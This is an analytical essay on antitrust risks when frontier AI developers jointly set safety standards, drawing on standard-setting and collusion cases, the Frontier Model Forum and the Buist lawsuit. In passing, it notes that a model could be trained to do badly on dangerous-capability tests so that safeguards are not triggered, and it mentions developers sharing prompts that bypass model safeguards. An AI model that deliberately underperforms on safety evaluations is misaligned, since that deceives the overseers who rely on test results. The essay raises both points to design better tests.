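In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke* (1961), a maker of gas burners for home heating had twice applied for the American Gas Association's seal of approval and failed to get it. The association ran its own laboratories, and its members included gas utilities and makers of competing burners. The company alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than some that had the seal, that the tests were not objective, and that competitors influenced the results. It also alleged that the utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it because the allegations, if true, described an illegal boycott.

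Being refused gas probably hurt Radiant more than the missing seal, since customers can't use a burner without gas. Some AI developers are in a similar position to the utilities. Google, for instance, makes models and also rents out the computers that other companies' models run on. If cloud companies agreed among themselves not to host a model that had failed the common test, D would have a complaint much like Radiant's. D might have to prove more, because in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) the Court limited the per se rule for such boycotts to groups with market power or control of something that competitors need. Large cloud companies might well meet that condition.

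*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) arose from a letter about a safety code for boilers. The society published the code, which most American states had written into law, and it required boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water ran low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices, but in 1971 it lost an important customer to Hydrolevel, whose version worked with a time delay. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee on the subject. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned with him a letter asking the society about devices with a time delay. The society's staff gave the letter to the same chairman to answer. His reply, sent on the society's letterhead, suggested that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers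 from buying Hydrolevel's.

The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had gained nothing from the scheme, because the two men had appeared to act with its authority. They had not changed a word of the code. The invented agreement could be abused in the same way. Its test requires a model to break into a network "without human help", and someone will have to decide whether a model that uses a hacking tool written by a human has had help. Careful drafting won't prevent abuse if a standards body lets one firm's employee answer such questions by letter. The body should publish each question with its answer, and nobody with a stake in the answer should write it.

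In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies blocked a competing product without breaking the standards body's rules. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt. An expert panel had approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit (the tubing that protects wires in a building) alongside steel, but the final decision lay with the members at the annual meeting, and anyone could become a member. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join and vote, including a sales director's wife, and directed them on the floor with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted as planned, they cast about 29 per cent of the votes, and the proposal would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

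Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence governments, which antitrust law generally permits. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members had economic interests, and because the vote had directly harmed the plastic conduit maker in the market. The Court objected to packing the meeting with voters who shared an interest in keeping a competitor out, but not to a company arguing hard for its view with accurate evidence.

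### The conditions for open standard-setting

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees US federal agencies for the president, instructs agencies in its Circular A-119 to prefer suitable private standards over writing their own. The circular, last revised in 2016, also describes the kind of body that should produce these standards. Interested parties must be able to take part on equal terms, and no single interest may dominate. The body must publish its procedures, give notice of meetings, allow time to study drafts, resolve objections fairly, and offer an impartial appeal on procedure. It must decide by consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

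These conditions have to work together. Anyone could join the fire association, which allowed the steel companies to recruit 230 people as members. A limit on each interest's share would have stopped them. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies in the United States, says that no category of interest should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that deals with safety. On a committee of twelve, developers could hold at most four seats, so A, B, C and D could take one each and would need the support of customers, independent researchers or others to pass anything.

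The Circular is an instruction to agencies, so a private group can ignore it without breaking the law. A group that follows it has better evidence of good faith and a better chance that agencies will adopt its standard. It can also use a statute that reduces the damages some standards bodies can face.

The European Commission's 2023 *Horizontal Guidelines*, which explain how it applies Article 101 to cooperation between competitors, contain two relevant sets of conditions. The first, in the chapter on standardisation, covers standards in general. An agreement normally raises no concern if participation is unrestricted, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can access the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The Commission accepts that a small group may sometimes need to do the early work to move quickly, provided that all competitors can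 take part at the major milestones. This would suit a hacking test, which a few experts could draft before anyone else comments.

A, B and C want to bind one another, so the condition that nobody has to comply does not suit them. The chapter on sustainability fits them better because it lets participants accept binding requirements, provided they remain free to apply higher standards. The clause on minimum safeguards meets this condition, but a ceiling like the one in the AdBlue case does not. All interested competitors must also be able to take part in choosing the standard, and participants may exchange sensitive information only where the work requires it. Outsiders must have access to the result without having to comply with it. Finally, the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants' combined market share is 20 per cent or less.

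Three frontier developers would probably have a combined market share above 20 per cent, so they would need to show that the safeguards don't raise prices much. They would also have to persuade the Commission that preventing AI disasters counts as sustainability. The Commission's examples include climate change, human rights and animal welfare, but not AI safety. A standard that doesn't meet these conditions isn't automatically illegal, because the Commission would assess it individually. Lawyers for A, B and C could make a good argument by analogy with the chapter, but they shouldn't promise their clients that it applies.

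### Five forums compared

The firms could write their standard in at least five kinds of forum.

| Forum | Who sees the drafts | Who decides | Who can be shut out | How rivals' secrets stay apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talks between rivals | The firms at the table | Each firm, by signing or refusing | Everyone else | The firms and their lawyers watch what they say |
| Industry association | Members and staff | Usually a board that members appoint | Anyone who doesn't meet the membership criteria | Staff can collect data and pass on only totals |
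| Open standards body | Anyone with an interest, and often the public | A balanced committee, by consensus | Nobody formally, but small firms may lack staff to attend | Participants must keep secrets out of the drafts |
| Common auditor with separate contracts | The auditor, and any client it consults | The auditor | Anyone the auditor refuses, or who can't pay | Each contract forbids the auditor to pass on a client's data |
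| Government body | Officials first, then the public if there is a consultation | Officials | Nobody formally, but large firms can lobby harder | Officials have a legal duty of confidentiality |

Direct talks between developers are the quickest option and the hardest to defend. If one developer's head of safety asks another's how long the new test will take, an honest answer may reveal when the second developer plans to release its model. An association can have its own staff handle these exchanges, which protects the developers' secrets. But the members have still made an agreement with one another, as the Supreme Court case involving the engineers' society showed.

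An open standards body comes closest to the conditions in the Circular, but an international standard commonly takes around three years to develop, while frontier developers release new models every few months. Openness also causes a problem specific to tests, because a developer that can read the tasks can train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if a high score triggers safeguards. The body can deal with this by publishing the rules for the test and letting only the testers see the tasks.

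If firms share an auditor, none of them needs to see another's data, but a court may still infer an agreement if they knowingly sign identical contracts. Payment is another problem. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If the figure is right, Accenture has a lot to lose by displeasing Anthropic. Developers could reduce this pressure by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors to them. The White House accord of September 2026 is looser. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. If each company hires its own auditor to check its own standards, customers still won't be able to compare the companies' results.

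The EU used a government-led process to produce its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code for the Commission, releasing three drafts before the final version and taking comments from about a thousand participants. This gave small developers and critics more chance to object than any private forum has. Some civil society groups still complained that the large developers had better access to the experts.

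*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes that the US Congress create an expert agency to enforce safety testing and transparency and to encourage competition. It contrasts this with the US government's actions in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. When a government bargains privately with one company at a time, outsiders can see no more than they could if developers negotiated directly with each other, and rivals may reasonably wonder what the company promised in return.

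The firms can split the work between forums. A balanced committee could set the threshold and the minimum safeguards in public. A few experts, or a government laboratory, could write the secret tasks, and auditors could run them. Firm D would then have a vote on the rules, and Firm A wouldn't have to show anyone its unreleased model. This is slower than direct talks, but most of the delay comes before the first edition. The committee can revise a number much faster than it can agree on a whole standard.

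### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers already have an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. At the founding, its members said they would admit organisations that build and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to the joint work. A strong commitment to safety is harder to prove than having built a frontier model, and if existing members judge that commitment, they are deciding whether to admit a competitor.

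In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models' safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse a model or break into a developer's systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, if one developer discovers a prompt that bypasses its model's safeguards, another can check whether the same prompt works on its own model before criminals try it.

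Most of this information is technical, and a company can act on it without knowing a rival's plans. Sharing it resembles sharing cyber threat information, which the US antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise concerns if properly designed, according to Mondaq. Information about capabilities is more sensitive. If company A warns company B that its unreleased model can design a dangerous virus, B also learns roughly how advanced the model is. The warning may well be worth that risk, but A can limit what B learns by describing the danger without giving the model's other results or its release date.

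The Forum doesn't publish the information its members exchange, because much of it would help attackers. It publishes reports and short briefs on how developers define risks and thresholds, test for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. Anyone, including D, can read and copy these. But they are mostly accounts of good practice, and members can differ on the actual threshold. This keeps the antitrust risk low, but it also means the Forum has not produced the kind of binding shared standard that A, B and C have in mind.

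### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's founders, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, now want a stronger body. Demis Hassabis modelled his July proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch.

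Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says they changed course because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李's Chinese summary of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first. If so, the government encouraged the talks even though it declined to supervise them. The companies may find this politically useful, but they shouldn't mistake it for permission under antitrust law.

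According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group hasn't settled whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, and some in the group doubt it has the resources to do enough. Nobody has yet said how the two would divide the work, or what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

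Membership is also unsettled. The Authority would write the criteria for which models need evaluation. The planners don't expect to cover Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round, but they might later if those developers' models become capable enough. Meta may welcome being left alone for now. But if the founders write the rules without giving it a vote, and it comes under those rules two years later, it will have the same complaint as D. The founders could avoid this by letting every developer that might later be covered take part from the start.

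The comparison with FINRA is also looser than the plan's name implies. US law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, a federal regulator must approve most of its rules, and it can fine or expel its members. Public members outnumber industry members on its board. FINRA's immunity from some lawsuits depends on its role under federal supervision. As reported, the Authority would start with none of these features. A developer that disliked a ruling could presumably leave, which reduces the danger of a cartel but also makes the Authority less useful as a regulator.

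The founders do seem to be looking for independent people. 李 lists possible leaders from both political camps, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano are respected experts, but the Authority would certify auditors, and METR could be one of them. The society had put Hydrolevel's rivals on the subcommittee because they were experts too. The Authority could still take advice from Barnes on how to test models, as long as someone else decides whether METR and its competitors qualify.

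### Would small developers be able to afford it?

David Sacks, the White House adviser, attacked the FINRA idea before the companies dropped federal oversight. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article, quotes him as calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. He expected models to wait in line for approval while China caught up. The companies' later plan addresses his complaint about a hidden government agency, but a private body can have a queue too. If one team needs three weeks to test each model, it can test about 17 a year, so nine out of 26 models would still be waiting at the end of the year. A rule that let founding members go first would let them use the queue to hold back everyone else.

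His other objection, about fixed costs, is easier to examine with numbers. Suppose that a full safety assessment costs $2 million. A developer with sales of $20 billion and one model family spends 0.01 per cent of its sales on it, and D, with sales of $10 million, spends 20 per cent. A company that adapts 200 small models for different customers would need $400 million if every one required the full assessment. But a standard can begin with a cheap screening test. If screening costs $s$ per model, a full assessment costs $F$, and $k$ of $n$ models need one, the total is

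$$ns + kF$$

If screening costs $10,000 a model and two of the 200 models go on to the full assessment, the company pays $6 million. The founders could reduce the burden further by charging each developer in proportion to its sales. Sacks is right that a uniform assessment would ruin makers of small custom models, but the people who write the standard can choose not to require one.

The developers usually answer that they want rules only for the biggest companies. In 2025 Anthropic suggested exempting smaller ones, for example those with annual revenue below $100 million. It also endorsed a Californian law that places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Sacks doubts that such limits would hold. In October 2026 he criticised a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that applied to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations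 (basic steps of computer arithmetic). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He added that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, so on this point he and the developers disagree mainly about where to set the limit and whether it should change.

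A fixed line in computing power does reach more companies every year. If a company trains with $c$ operations today and multiplies that by $g$ each year, it crosses a limit of $T$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(T/c)}{\ln g}$$

years. A start-up that now uses a tenth of the limit and doubles its computing power annually gets there in about 3.3 years, by which time the leading models will be far ahead. A limit that moves with the frontier would spare it. But whether the limit should move depends on its purpose. If the worry is that the most advanced models may have dangers nobody has found yet, only the leaders need the extra scrutiny, and the line should rise with them. A model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous even if the leaders could do the same three years earlier, so a threshold for a known danger should stay where it is. The 3-in-10 hacking threshold is of this type.

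Safety advocates make a related point against exempting small companies altogether. As Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes, they have long worried about smaller models that users can download and alter until few guardrails are left. Critics of the developers see a commercial motive in rules for such models. The American Conservative suggests that free, open models may be the greatest long-term threat to the business of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. A company may sincerely believe that a competitor's product is unsafe and also profit from saying so, as the makers of steel conduit may have done.

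In 2023 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, a French developer known for its open-weight models, argued that the EU should regulate the products people build with AI models and not the models themselves. Yet in July 2025 Mistral was among the first companies to say they would sign the EU's code of practice, while Meta, which is far bigger, refused. A single case proves little, but this one suggests that cost is not the only thing that decides whether a developer accepts a standard. Mistral had been able to comment on the drafts, and the code has simpler procedures for smaller companies.

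Opponents of monopoly have a broader suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the big developers' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". (Hanley has worked as a legal analyst at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power.) Hanley and Rao still propose a structure for safety talks between the companies until the government takes the lead. Their proposal is compatible with Mondaq's advice that companies adopt safeguards on who participates and how the group governs itself, and assess whether the arrangement will exclude anyone.

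For A, B and C, such an assessment would point directly to the filters. If the standard required them, no open-weight model could comply, even if D had paid a reduced fee for the test and sat on the committee. The committee could instead define the safeguard by its result, for instance that the model succeeds in fewer than 1 of 10 hacking runs after an expert has spent a week trying to defeat its protections. A and B could meet this requirement with filters, and D could meet it by removing material about hacking from the model's training data, if that works. With an open-weight model, the expert would have to be free to delete any filter and retrain the model, because customers could do the same. D's model might well fail this test, but it would fail because of what it can do, and D would have helped to write the rule.

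## Whether publication lowers the suspicion of collusion

Once the committee has settled the common test, the threshold and the minimum safeguards, firms A, B and C have to decide whether to publish their agreement. The obvious argument for publishing is that cartels hide, so firms that publish look less like one. But publication gives any plaintiff the text of the agreement, and competitors can use public statements to negotiate with one another. Published information may also help the firms catch a member that breaks the rules, which would make a cartel more durable as well as a safety pact.

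### What secrecy and openness prove

People who fix prices rarely sign an agreement, so plaintiffs usually have to prove one with circumstantial evidence. Secret meetings, code names and destroyed notes help plaintiffs do this, because companies with an innocent purpose seldom use them. A company that acts openly doesn't leave this kind of evidence. But openness is much weaker evidence of innocence than secrecy is of guilt.

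Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a pact like this one hides an understanding to limit safety. Suppose also that honest firms publish their agreements 90 per cent of the time, and firms with something to hide 45 per cent of the time. If A, B and C publish, the outsider's suspicion should fall to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.45}{0.2 \times 0.45 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.11$$

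An outsider's suspicion of collusion should rise by 38 percentage points, to about 58 per cent, if the developers don't publish, and fall by 9 points if they do. But once every developer publishes as a matter of course, those that collude publish as often as those that don't, so an outsider can infer nothing from publication.

This calculation concerns only what the firms might be hiding. If a clause they publish is itself an illegal restraint, publication doesn't make it legal. The Washington lawyers whose boycott was held illegal in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) had acted openly. They signed a petition for higher pay for defending poor people, and in September 1983 about 90 per cent of the roughly 100 lawyers who regularly did this work stopped taking new cases. They then arranged events to attract the press, and got some favourable editorials. The city gave in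 within about two weeks.

An appeals court thought the boycott should be judged under a more lenient test than the per se rule because it carried a political message. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that every boycott has an expressive element, so an exception for expressive boycotts would leave a huge gap in the law. The lawyers had been free to lobby for higher fees, but not to jointly refuse work until they got them.

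Courts have also approved arrangements that competitors kept private. The table compares the lawyers' boycott with four other cases: *Sugar Institute v. United States* (1936), *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Association v. United States* (1925), *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), and *United States v. Andreas* (2000), which concerned a cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive.

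| | Unlawful | Lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Published | *Trial Lawyers*: lawyers announced a boycott to raise their fees. *Sugar Institute*: refiners announced their prices and agreed not to depart from them | *Maple Flooring*: manufacturers published statistics on past sales and stocks |
| Kept private | *Andreas*: producers met secretly to fix prices and sales volumes | *Cement Manufacturers*: manufacturers exchanged information about builders' orders and unpaid bills |

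The sugar refiners made open pricing a principle in order to end secret discounts. Each announced its prices in advance, and all agreed to sell only at their announced prices. The Supreme Court objected only to the steps the refiners took to make everyone keep to those prices, not to the announcements. This is a problem for A, B and C, because a shared minimum is useful only if they promise to keep to it. They would have to defend that promise on the ground that it sets a minimum for safety without restricting prices or release dates.

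The Court decided the flooring and cement cases on the same day. The flooring makers' statistics appeared in trade journals that 90 to 95 per cent of their customers read, which counted in their favour. The cement makers shared information only within their association, and the Court approved that too. Builders could reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price, and some reserved the same amount from several suppliers, then took all of it if the price rose. Suppliers could detect this by exchanging information. The Court found no agreement on prices or output in either case. The Frontier Model Forum's private exchange of information about attacks on models looks more like the cement makers' arrangement than like the lysine meetings, though no court appears to have ruled on it.

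Publication also has a smaller legal benefit, because it can help keep the time limit on lawsuits running. A private plaintiff normally has four years to sue for antitrust damages, but courts suspend the limit if the defendants fraudulently concealed what they did. It would be hard to accuse A, B and C of concealing a text on their own websites. They could still face lawsuits after four years, because a plaintiff can often sue over fresh harm from an agreement that is still in effect.

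### How competitors can collude in public

Competitors who never meet can reach an understanding by announcing what each will do if the others do the same. This is called signalling, and the best-known example concerns air fares. Around 1990, US airlines sent their fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which passed them on to travel agents and to every other airline at least once a day. Airlines could file fares before they went on sale, so an airline could file a $50 increase to start in two weeks, see whether its competitors filed the same increase, and withdraw or postpone its own if they didn't. It didn't have to sell any tickets at the higher price while it waited.

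The airlines also used fare codes to link one route to another. If airline X offered a discount from airline Y's home city, Y could offer one from X's home city with a matching code and the same expiry date, and X would understand that both discounts could end together. The US Justice Department sued eight airlines and the publishing company in December 1992, and estimated that the practice had cost passengers up to $1.9 billion. The defendants settled without admitting anything, and the settlement largely ended the advance notice of fare increases. It may not have achieved much, since Amalia Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, found that fares fell during the investigation and rose again after the settlement.

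Two companies, Valassis and News America, printed nearly all the coupon booklets that came with American newspapers, and by 2004 they were in a price war. That July, the head of Valassis told investors on a conference call that his company would stop pursuing News America's customers and charge at least $6 for a full page per thousand copies. He added that the price war would resume if News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated the speech as an invitation to collude, without claiming that News America had accepted. Such an invitation can violate the FTC Act even without the agreement that the Sherman Act requires. In 2006 Valassis agreed to an order not to do it again. U-Haul, which rents out trucks, agreed to a similar order in 2010 after its chief executive had urged a competitor to match its higher rates, partly on a call with investors.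 Only the FTC can enforce that part of the FTC Act, so a private plaintiff would need to show that a competitor had accepted the invitation.

The European Commission faced the same problem with container shipping. Fourteen shipping lines regularly announced rate increases on their websites and in the trade press, usually three to five weeks ahead. The announcements gave the size of the increase but not the full price, and the lines were not bound by them. The Commission was concerned that the lines learned a good deal about one another's intentions from these announcements, which were of little use to customers. In 2016 it accepted commitments from the lines, without finding that they had broken the law. The lines agreed to announce prices no more than 31 days ahead, include the main surcharges, and treat the announced price as a maximum.

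Not every early announcement is suspect. In its *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the EU's Court of Justice overturned most of the Commission's findings against pulp producers who had announced their prices every quarter. Their customers, who made paper, had wanted the prices early so that they could plan. The Court thought that the announcements did not remove any producer's uncertainty about what the others would do, and that the prices could plausibly have moved together for reasons other than collusion. In both the shipping and the pulp case, it mattered a great deal whether customers could use the information.

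A, B and C could have the same problem if they replaced their private notice of release dates with a public calendar. If A posts a tentative date in March and B posts one in May, A can move to May without losing any orders, since nobody has been able to order the March model. The shipping remedy wouldn't work well here, because a developer bound to its date would have to release a model even if late tests showed it was dangerous. It would be simpler for A to announce a date only once the model has passed its tests.

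Promises about safety can also be signals to rivals. "We will not release a model above the threshold without these safeguards" is a promise to the public, and A can keep it whatever B does. "We will wait 60 days as long as B and C do, and otherwise we will release at once" has the same structure as the Valassis offer. A cautious company may have honest reasons to make its promise conditional, because waiting alone could lose it customers and do little for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. On his reading, the prospectus contains a condition about rivals but lacks the details that made the Valassis speech an offer, such as a figure and a threat. Companies also have a legal duty to tell investors about important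 risks. A developer that wants to reduce suspicion further can address the condition to the government by saying that it would support a law that slowed everyone.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is a fairly direct test of whether companies can make an illegal agreement through essays and posts. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs live in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. Stan reports that they allege a horizontal agreement (one between direct competitors) and ask for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

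The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis that day as acceptance. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes their claim that consumers suffer when the main rivals agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but they call agreeing on it a "shortcut". Their argument that companies may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers in 1978.

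Stan notes that the plaintiffs have only public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs present this as a strength, writing that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". If they are right, conducting the exchange in public provided the evidence for their case and did nothing to protect the companies.

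The plaintiffs focus on what the executives said about antitrust law. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. The plaintiffs reply that nobody has issued one, Congress has passed no exemption, and no agency forced the companies to act. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. A day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that they showed intent by going ahead without one.

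This part of their argument seems weaker than it first looks. A company that asks whether something is legal may simply be careful, and if courts treated the question as a confession, fewer companies would ask it in public. Altman's sentence is also narrower than the summary suggests. After welcoming a federal framework of consistent safety requirements, he said OpenAI need not wait to "begin the work of providing this confidence". That work could easily mean common tests and outside evaluators, with no promise to slow down. Lehane's remark is probably more useful to the plaintiffs, because it points to private discussions whose records they can ask for if the case proceeds.

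The evidence also differs between defendants. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but agreeing with an opinion doesn't commit SpaceXAI to anything. The plaintiffs date the start of the coordination to the July statement about competitive pressure, but the people who signed it were employees asking the US government for help. As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's main business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic could cite that passage as evidence that it never agreed to hold back.

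Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must state facts that make an agreement plausible before their case can proceed. The customers in that case accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Their evidence included a newspaper interview in which the head of one company said that entering another's territory might make quick money but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court ruled that the case should be dismissed because each company had good reasons of its own not to enter the others' territories. The plaintiffs in *Buist* have more evidence, since the executives answered a specific proposal, by name, within a day, but the plaintiffs still need to show that the answers were commitments.

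A case about baggage fees is a closer parallel. In October 2008 the head of AirTran told investors that his airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but would rather not do so before Delta, its main competitor in Atlanta. Delta announced a fee about two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued in 2009, and in 2010 a judge let the case go ahead. The airlines won in 2017, largely because Delta could show that it had its own reasons for the fee, and an appeals court agreed in 2018. A developer might therefore need most of a decade to win a case like *Buist*.

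The plaintiffs would also have to prove how much the alleged slowdown cost them. If a subscriber pays $20 a month for a product that would cost $19 in a competitive market with equally slow progress, the loss is $1 a month. For a hypothetical class of 10 million subscribers, that is $120 million over a year, or $360 million after trebling. But the $1 would be hard to establish, because nobody has seen the models that the companies would have released without the alleged agreement.

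The first reports included no response from the companies, and the known disputes since then have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate its case from those of the other defendants and take it to arbitration, a private alternative to a trial. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. By 16 November, the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI's case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on whether the September statements could amount to an agreement.

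A group of nonprofits, including Public Citizen, has sued the same four companies and Meta for nearly the opposite reason. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, they want a Californian court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits also quote the executives on the danger that AI could destroy civilisation. A developer that publicly describes the dangers of its work and what it wants its rivals to do about them can expect both kinds of plaintiff to quote it.

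### How publication helps firms keep an agreement

Publication also affects whether the firms keep their agreement. Suppose each firm earns $C$ per period while everyone complies, and a firm that secretly cheats earns $D$ per period until the others notice. They notice after $L$ periods and abandon the agreement for good, after which each firm earns $N$ per period. Cheating is more profitable than complying until it is noticed, and firms earn less without the agreement than with it, so $D > C > N$. The discount factor $d$, between 0 and 1, is the amount a firm would accept today in place of 1 in the next period, so a patient firm has a $d$ close to 1.

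A firm that always complies earns a total worth

$$\frac{C}{1-d}$$

A firm that cheats earns $D$ for $L$ periods and $N$ from then on, which is worth

$$\frac{D(1-d^L) + d^L N}{1-d}$$

Complying is at least as good if $C \ge D - d^L(D-N)$, which means

$$d^L \ge \frac{D-C}{D-N}$$

If $C = 10$, $D = 15$ and $N = 6$, the right-hand side is 5/9. The agreement then holds if $d$ is at least 0.56 when the others notice cheating after one period, or at least 0.86 when they take four. For a firm with $d = 0.8$, complying is worth 50 in total. Cheating is worth 39 if the others notice after one period, but about 57 if they take four. The firm would therefore comply if it expected to be caught within a quarter (one period), but cheat if it expected detection to take a year (four periods).

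If A, B and C publish only the text of their agreement, everyone knows that a model above the threshold must have certain filters, but nobody outside firm A can easily see whether A installed them. $L$ may not change, although an employee or journalist who has read the promise is more likely to recognise a breach. If an outside tester publishes compliance results for each firm every quarter instead of every year, $L$ could fall from four quarters to one.

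The formula applies equally to a price cartel, which would gain just as much from quarterly figures on its members' prices but may not need to publish them. The lysine producers, for example, kept $L$ short in complete secrecy by reporting their monthly sales to one member, who tallied them.

Public results help a safety pact in a way they wouldn't help a price cartel. When customers learn that a cartel member has cut its prices, they buy from it, so publicity makes cheating more profitable. If customers learn that a developer has skipped its safeguards, some may leave. Suppose this lowers $D$ from 15 to 12. With $L = 4$, the agreement then needs a $d$ of 0.76 instead of 0.86. It is uncertain how many customers would leave, and some may prefer a model with fewer filters.

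The type of result the tester reports also matters. If it reports only whether each firm met the minimum, the other firms can identify any that fell below it, but not any that exceeded it. If it reports exactly how much each firm spends on safeguards, the firms could also use the figures to enforce an upper limit on that spending.

Two of the model's assumptions make it less encouraging for a safety pact. The first is that the parties punish a cheat by giving up the agreement. When a cartel collapses, customers get lower prices, but if A, B and C all dropped their safeguards because one of them had cheated, the public would bear much of the harm. The developers would do better to agree on a milder penalty, such as suspending the cheat's right to say that it meets the standard. The second is that later periods matter. A developer that expects one decisive breakthrough to settle the race will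 give little weight to what comes afterwards. If its $d$ is 0.5, it will cheat in this example even if the others notice after a single period.

### Evidence from concrete, petrol and air travel

In 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to collect and publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for certain grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Builders had been buying concrete at confidential discounts, and the authority thought that publishing prices would help buyers. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, when general inflation was only 1 or 2 per cent, and that the firms' prices moved closer together.

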